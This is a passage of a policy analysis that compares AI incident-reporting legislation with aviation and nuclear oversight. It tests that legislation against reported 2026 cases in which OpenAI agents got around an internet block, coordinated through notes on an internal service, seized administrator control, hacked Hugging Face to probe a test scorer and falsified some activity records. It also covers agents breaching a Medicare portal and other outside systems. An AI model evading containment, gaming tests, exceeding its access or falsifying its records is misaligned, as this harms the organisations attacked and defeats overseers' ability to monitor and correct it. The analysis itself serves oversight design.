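Boeing could have described each of these as a detail, and the FAA knew that the software existed. But Boeing also had a motive to play the software down, because a new system could mean a longer approval and more pilot training. In internal notes from 2013, Boeing employees proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. One of them later stood trial for fraud, and a jury acquitted him.

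The FAA also relied on Boeing's employees to do much of its checking. The law lets it authorise a manufacturer's staff to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 survey, 39% of them reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee found that some had known about the slow reaction or the missing alert and had not told the FAA.

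An advisory committee to the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system of delegation was effective, and a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than officials can. More information might not have prevented the second MAX crash. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came three months later.

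In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA specified safety-critical information, including how a system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command might fail. They must also report any later discovery or design change that would materially alter that information. The FAA individually approves the manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf and gives them advisers at the agency. Their supervisors at the manufacturer may not interfere with that work.

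The reform has not removed the conflict of interest. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still affect these employees' pay and their ranking for furloughs. In January 2024 a fuselage panel blew off a MAX in flight. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, later told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories.

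An IVO under the July bill would be better placed than Boeing's delegated staff, because its employees would not work for the developer. But a developer could still leave a bad test result out of its quarterly internal-use summary, and the bill doesn't require the developer to update a summary when something changes.

A better rule would list what companies must report, such as every test in which a safeguard failed and every major increase in a model's permissions. It would also require an update whenever a change made an earlier filing misleading. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that major changes trigger a fresh review. That would have caught the 2016 redesign of the Boeing software if someone outside Boeing had decided which changes were major.

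### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at power plants, so it doesn't have to wait for operators to decide what is relevant. It began doing this in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A site normally has at least two resident inspectors, who have an office there, attend plant meetings, watch tests and read the log in which staff record equipment problems. The NRC moves inspectors after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff.

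NRC rules give these inspectors the same immediate access to the plant as its regular employees. The company may not tell staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. An inspector can therefore walk into a control room at 3 a.m. and see how people behave when they don't expect visitors. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports but withholds details that could help an attacker.

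Inspectors stationed at a plant can still miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold back the pressure. The acid had left deposits for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC's own review found that both the agency and the plant's owner had failed to follow up on relevant warnings from other reactors. The owner had also given the NRC misleading information and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

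Stationing two inspectors at each of about five very large AI developers would take only ten people, though the government would struggle to match the salaries of qualified people. The inspectors would need to see the developer's list of training runs, its internal incident messages and the records of which models can use which systems, because they would learn little from walking around the offices. Rotating inspectors would matter more than it does at a power plant, because an inspector might hope for a job at the developer that could pay several times a government salary.

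The July bill provides for no resident inspectors. The embedded evaluators that some developers have promised would not be government employees.

### The nuclear industry's private inspections

After Three Mile Island, the owners of American nuclear plants created an inspectorate of their own, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. All the country's commercial nuclear operators belong to it. About every two years, it sends a team, including experienced staff from other companies' plants, to spend a couple of weeks at a site. The team watches people work, writes a detailed report for the plant's managers and scores the plant from 1 to 5.

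The institute, an industry body, doesn't publish the reports or the scores. Under an agreement with the institute, NRC staff can read an evaluation, usually at the plant, but generally don't take a copy. In *Critical Mass v. NRC*, an anti-nuclear group sought the institute's safety reports.

The institute cannot fine or close a plant, so it relies on embarrassment. Chief executives learn each other's scores at a private annual meeting. In March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. In early 1988 the institute's president wrote to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and called the situation an embarrassment to the industry. The company's two top executives left soon afterward.

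Plant owners also face financial pressure. The plants' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the scores when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owner of every reactor in the country may have to contribute more than $150 million per reactor. A badly run plant therefore puts its competitors at financial risk. AI developers share no such liability, and an insurer would find it hard to set a premium for a catastrophe that has never happened.

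Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, probably deserves some credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules in the same period and operators gained experience. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a largely admiring study of the institute, Joseph Rees argued that its peer pressure worked partly because the NRC could close plants.

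Critics object that people who live near a plant cannot read the most candid assessment of it or tell whether the NRC read about a serious weakness and did nothing. In the 1990s Public Citizen, which had obtained some of the confidential evaluations, said they described many problems missing from the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. The institute's supporters reply that managers would be less open with visiting colleagues if the reports became public. Both are probably right, which is a good reason to have a second inspector whose reports the public can read. The NRC fills that role for nuclear power, but AI currently has no such inspector.

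The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing in AI to the nuclear industry's institute, but the Forum doesn't inspect its members. Mitch and colleagues expected an industry-led certification scheme for AI security to have lenient standards and companies to have only weak incentives to join. However, they thought that developers might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped to write them. Competition would be another obstacle, because frontier developers sell to the same customers and would be showing their weaknesses to rivals. When the nuclear institute began, most of its members sold electricity in separate territories, so they could help another plant without losing customers.

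### Who should receive an AI near miss?

The NASA system works because its operator has no role in punishment. The Under Secretary's channel would lack that separation, because state attorneys general who could sue would also receive the reports. A national laboratory or a non-profit such as MITRE would be better placed to receive reports of near misses. If an engineer accidentally left a biological-weapons filter off for a week and nobody was harmed, the engineer or the developer could report it within 10 days and avoid a penalty for the mistake. The arrangement would not cover a theft of model weights, just as the aviation arrangement does not cover accidents.

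NASA gives back the reporter's name and destroys the original report, so it often has to rely on an airport or an FAA office to fix the problem. That procedure would not work well for AI, because usually only the developer can fix its own filter. The recipient of a report should therefore keep the company's name on record until it has confirmed the fix, but not disclose it to anyone who could sue.

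### When removing the name isn't enough

In April 2019 the aviation data pool had 47 scheduled airlines, according to NBAA (2019). Someone who read an anonymous report from one of them and guessed at random which airline had sent it would have been right about 2% of the time. With five very large AI developers, the chance of guessing correctly is 20%, or 25% if the reader is one of the other developers and can rule itself out. If the report mentions that the model was released the month before, there may be only one candidate.

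Totals have the same weakness. If the Under Secretary's anonymised report to Congress gave a total of four incidents in a year, a developer that had suffered three of them would know that its competitors had suffered only one.

Individual employees are even easier to identify. NASA receives reports from thousands of pilots, but only half a dozen people at a developer may have worked on a particular safety test. Even with the name removed, their manager could probably work out who had described it, so the law would have to forbid retaliation. The 2020 aviation act extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers, but the July bill has nothing similar.

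Omitting details from a warning would help somewhat. The warning could describe the technical cause and the repair, and leave out the date, the model and the sequence of events. But other developers may need those details to check whether they have the same problem, so omitting them quickly makes the warning useless.

The nuclear institute's approach would suit an industry this small better. Its members know which plant did badly, and they keep the information among themselves. AI developers could likewise receive a full account, under the limits on use that the Frontier Model Forum's members have already accepted, and the public could receive a shorter version later. This would depend on developers respecting those limits, so they should face a penalty for using a rival's near miss to win customers.

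### Attackers and missing measurements

Anyone can search NASA's database of aviation safety reports, and people have done so more than 420,000 times since 2006. Public access is mostly harmless because a description of a confusing taxiway doesn't help anyone cause a crash. But a description of how a user got past a biological-weapons filter would show others how to do the same until every developer with that weakness had fixed it. An AI reporting system would therefore have to send warnings privately first and publish the technical lesson after the repair. Software companies already handle many security flaws this way.

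AI also lacks an agreed definition of a near miss. People in aviation could not agree on what counts as a close encounter, even though they can measure the distance between two aircraft in feet. "Loss of control" of an AI model has no unit of measurement, and five developers would probably count it in five different ways. If the definition is too broad, false alarms can also become a problem. The NTSB cited research estimating that 81% to 87% of the collision alerts that air traffic controllers receive are nuisance alerts, which can lead them to respond poorly to real ones.

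The Under Secretary could start with things that every developer can count in the same way, such as the hours a required safeguard was not working, the number of accounts able to copy a model's weights, and the time between a model's unauthorised action and a person noticing it. These figures would not measure how likely a catastrophe is, but they would let an official see, for example, that one developer takes two days to notice an unauthorised action while another takes ten minutes, and ask the first developer why.

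## Would these channels have worked in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published accounts on 26 August. The dates in these accounts show when the company knew what, which can be compared with what the July bill would have required it to report. Three other cases, at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test the same rules.

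The bill could not have applied to the attack, because its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's public statement. This section assumes that the bill was already in force, the Under Secretary's office was open, and an IVO was working at OpenAI. The company might have acted differently under such a law, so the exercise is more useful for testing the bill's wording than for predicting events.

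### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report traces the problem to training runs in May. Some agents needed files from the internet to finish their tasks, but OpenAI had blocked their access to it. They looked for ways around the block and began leaving each other notes on an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet.

In late June, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym took control of the same service. The test measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI runs it with some safeguards off to see the model's full ability. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and tightened its restrictions. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

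| Date | What happened | Who knew | Days until OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet despite the block | A team inside OpenAI | 55 |
| 27 June | An alert leads to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's incident responders | 23 |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have had administrator control of the internal service | OpenAI's incident responders | 15 |
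| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | Nobody at OpenAI | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent | The public | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's incident responders | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | Both companies | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role | The public | |

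Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The responders on 27 June worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. Yet in early July, according to the company, the leaders in charge of incident response, who could have kept the tests switched off, did not know that the board existed or did not see why it mattered.

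### Did OpenAI lose control?

The attack would have been reportable only if it counted as a critical safety incident. The bill's clause on stolen model weights doesn't cover the credentials, data and private code that the agents took from Hugging Face. The clause on harm requires a catastrophe, and a hack of one company's servers that injured nobody almost certainly isn't one. The attack could then qualify only as "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define, or as deception.

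OpenAI had not asked the models to hack Hugging Face, and for nine days it didn't know that they had, so it couldn't respond by stopping the tests. It could still have argued that it never lost control, since it had asked the models to hack something and was able to stop the tests soon after it investigated the July alerts.

The wording of the U.S. House text mostly supports reporting. It excludes evaluations only in the clause on deception, which suggests that loss of control during a test counts as an incident. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use, so the sponsors evidently expected reports about unreleased models. The incident definition also omits the word "deployed", whereas the clause on state law refers to loss of control over "a deployed model".

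A developer's lawyer would have one decent reply, which is that the agents evaded control for a while but OpenAI never lost control. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading control", and courts usually assume that Congress means different things by different words. This argument is weaker than the others, but it might be enough to justify waiting.

A better definition would cover any case in which a model gains access that its developer had denied it. Under this definition, OpenAI would not have had to report the agent that tried and failed to get around the internet block on 8 May, but it would have had to report the other agents that had succeeded by 26 May. Counting only successes would keep the number of reports manageable, although a company whose agents often gain such access would still have to file many.

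The deception clause might also apply. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained some falsified entries, all small in scale. ExploitGym tests hacking, so OpenAI could hardly call it an evaluation designed to elicit deception. But the company could say that a few small trials did not materially increase catastrophic risk.

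Other laws would have done worse. California's SB-53 would not have covered the attack, because nobody was hurt. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would probably have missed it too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began inside a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

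### When would the 72 hours have started?

The answer depends on which discovery gave OpenAI a reasonable belief that it had lost control of a model. Four dates are plausible:

- If the clock started on 26 May, the report was due on 29 May, 43 days before the attack began.
- If it started on 27 June, the report was due on 30 June, 11 days before.
- If it started on 5 July, the report was due on 8 July, three days before.
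- If it started on 20 July, the report was due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI had told the public.

On a sensible reading, the clock would have started by 5 July at the latest, by which time responders had found that agents held administrator powers over a company system that nobody had given them. An official who sued over the earliest date would face another gap in the bill, which starts the clock when "a frontier developer learns" the facts but doesn't say whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, so the team that noticed the internet access in May might have started the clock without realising it. In that case, a first report from OpenAI on 20 July would have been 52 days late, with a possible penalty of $52 million.

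The Under Secretary could prevent such disputes by requiring developers to give every employee a way to flag a possible incident, and by counting the 72 hours from the first flag. A company might respond by discouraging employees from flagging incidents, so the rule would need protection against retaliation, which the bill lacks.

None of these channels would have shortened the nine days between the start of the attack and when OpenAI discovered its role. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. A reporting deadline that starts when a company believes an incident has occurred does not make the company detect it sooner, and it gives a company that monitors its agents badly more time to report than one that monitors them well.

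OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the company did not apply them to these tests. The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements for safety frameworks to demand automatic monitoring of any internal test run with safeguards off. Each incident report could also state how long the developer took to notice the problem, which would let officials compare companies.

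### What the government would have received

Suppose the Under Secretary had received the bill's required brief report on 8 July. An alert official might have called OpenAI to ask whether the tests were still running, and would have heard that they had resumed the day before. But nobody in the government could have ordered OpenAI to stop them unless the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could have demanded an extra assessment from the IVO, but it would very likely not have been ready by 11 July. If the report had arrived on 29 May, there would have been enough time for an assessment.

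A report on 23 July would have been almost useless as a warning. OpenAI had already stopped the test and told the public, and an incident report would not have had to include as much detail as OpenAI published. The full technical account came 37 days after OpenAI made the link. Public attention probably did more to produce that account than the bill would have, because the bill sets no deadline for a final report.

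Hugging Face might have been a better source. It had told law enforcement about the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model. Under the bill, it could have sent this evidence to the Under Secretary as a member of the public.

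An official who had reports from both companies might have connected the two. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had known for weeks that agents in its hacking test were going beyond their limits. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe. The companies compared evidence three days later. But the Under Secretary would not have to review a report from the public. Requiring the Under Secretary to review any report from an organisation that an AI system has attacked would add little work and might save days.

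### What the IVO and Congress would have received

The IVO would not have received anything automatically, because the bill gives it a right to records on request but doesn't require a developer to tell it about an incident. If the IVO had asked the leaders of incident response in early July whether agents were communicating, they might honestly have said they didn't know. But the IVO would have found the message board if it had read the file on the 27 June alert.

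An IVO that then decided its last favourable finding was no longer valid would have had seven days to tell the Under Secretary. If it had decided this on 28 June, the government would have received a report by 5 July. If developers had to copy incident reports and serious security alerts to their IVO, the IVO would depend less on luck to learn of them.

OpenAI's quarterly summary of internal use might have mentioned the events of May and June. But the company could have left them out if it judged that agents reaching the internet did not pose a catastrophic risk.

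Congress would have received even less information. If the yearly reports had already begun, the attack would have appeared as part of a total the following January, more than five months after members read about it in the news. The commerce and judiciary committees would have learned of any emergency order within three days, but there was little reason to issue one because OpenAI had stopped the test by the time anyone outside the company knew whose agents were responsible. A committee that wanted to know why staff let the test continue on 27 June would have had to ask OpenAI.

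### Six days inside OpenAI

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, instead of the two days originally planned. OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data, and each visit led them to revise their report substantially.

At first they worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300 records, some of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They saw far more than most outside evaluators do, but an IVO would have stronger rights.

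| | METR and Redwood | An IVO under the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Whether safeguards are adequate |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | Continuous |
| Records | Those that OpenAI extracted and shared | Anything reasonably necessary, on request |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The developer could redact only the public version, on listed grounds |
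| Full findings | OpenAI | The developer and the Under Secretary |
| Payment | None, apart from about $400,000 in computing credits | Presumably a fee from the developer |

METR acknowledges that, under the terms, the investigators did not examine the training runs in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or its response. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and could not confirm its claims. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

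Some limits on the investigation came from the incident itself. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator powers over the system that stored their messages, and OpenAI copied the messages the next day. METR therefore can't rule out that agents altered them, though it thinks this unlikely. The records were also too long for three people to read, so much of the analysis was done by AI agents, which the investigators describe as often unreliable. The investigators relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. An IVO would face the same volume of text, and the Under Secretary should expect the IVO to use another company's model for at least part of the work.

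METR also admits to a conflict of interest that a statute could remove. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB gets after a plane crash. An IVO would have less reason than METR to hold back, because the developer could not refuse to have an IVO at all, although it could still choose a different one.

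### What did the outsiders add?

METR explained the agents' motives better than OpenAI's chronology does. OpenAI writes that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They already had a way to produce a passing answer, but believed the scorer would check how they had got it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

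METR's account suggests that the tasks were broken and that the agents would go to great lengths to pass them, so hiding the answers better might not have been enough to prevent the attack. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, that roughly 700 had joined the attack, and that some took part despite recognising that it was outside their task. A regulator who read only that "a model" had escaped would misunderstand what had happened.

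Neither report establishes why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June, or why the company restarted it in July. METR had agreed not to assess the company's response, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, which it says helped validate its understanding of the incident. But according to the technical report, CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, so OpenAI might claim legal privilege over some of that work and withhold it from an IVO.

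METR had set out a fuller plan the day before its first visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggested narrower early investigations to establish basic facts. The Under Secretary could do the same with the bill's power to order extra assessments, asking for a short factual report within two weeks and a full one later.

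### Three more cases

OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access in June to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It told the Australian government on 10 September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of outside systems during evaluations going back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident during a May test. When only the month of an event is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay.

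| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When the company told outsiders | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (public) | 9 to 10 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | 72 to 101 days |
| Anthropic, evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
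| Google, test | May | By September | September | 93 to 152 days |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow both to discover the access and to report it. It took between 32 and 91 days to find out, and the 72-hour rule would not have changed that. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government. Even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, a report under the July bill would have been due on 3 September, a week before it told Australia. But that report would have gone to the US government, and the bill doesn't require a developer to notify an organisation, at home or abroad, when its model breaks into that organisation's systems. Congress should add that duty, since the victim is usually the only one who can change the passwords and check what is missing.

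Whether OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare case also depends on the definition of "loss of control". If the agent that accessed the government health portal did not deceive OpenAI or cause a catastrophe, no other clause would apply. A definition based on denied access would cover the case only if OpenAI had told the agent to stay out of such systems or had blocked its access. Congress could cover such cases by also counting any unauthorised entry into someone else's computers.

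That wording would also cover Anthropic's breaches and rule out any argument that a test is a special case. The clock for each breach would have started when Anthropic had good reason to believe that a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The time from April to July doesn't show whether Anthropic would have met the deadline, because most of it may have passed before anyone at the company noticed the breaches. The time that passed in Google's case doesn't show whether Google would have met the deadline either, and the clock there would have started only if the model had escaped its limits.

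The Under Secretary would have gained most from seeing these cases together. If Anthropic and Google had noticed and reported theirs promptly, the office would have known before July that tests at two companies had gone wrong, and could have warned OpenAI to check its own tests. Congress would have seen only a total for the year, of up to four incidents, and could not have told from it that two were at the same company or that most had begun in tests.

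### Would a containment rule have helped?

Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam (D-Virginia) hoped to add language on containing models to the bill in response to the Hugging Face attack, and was pushing for a committee to amend it in September. In mid-September, Obernolte was still hoping for a first hearing in November, according to Saxena. Lau and colleagues mention neither containment nor a definition of loss of control in their account of Trahan's revision.

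A duty to keep models contained would have added little on its own, because OpenAI already meant to isolate these agents. The isolation failed partly because the agents found previously unknown flaws in the internal service. No statute can prevent that, and a developer that had taken reasonable care could fairly object to a penalty.

A rule about what happens after containment fails would have been more useful. Congress could require a developer to stop a test when a model gets past its limits, and to restart only after someone outside the testing team has reviewed what the model did. Under that rule, OpenAI's on-call staff could not have let the test continue after 27 June. A reviewer in early July would have had reason to read the agents' messages before approving a restart, and would have seen them helping each other get around the restrictions.

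Developers run these tests to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it, so stopping them often for false alarms could delay that knowledge or tempt staff to define an escape narrowly. To limit these risks, the rule could apply only to tests run with safeguards switched off, and the IVO could do its review within a day or two. OpenAI's own pause in July lasted about two days. During the pause, the company closed the routes that agents had already used but left the service they had abused connected to the internet. After 20 July, it cut the tests' network access and removed the service from the research environment.
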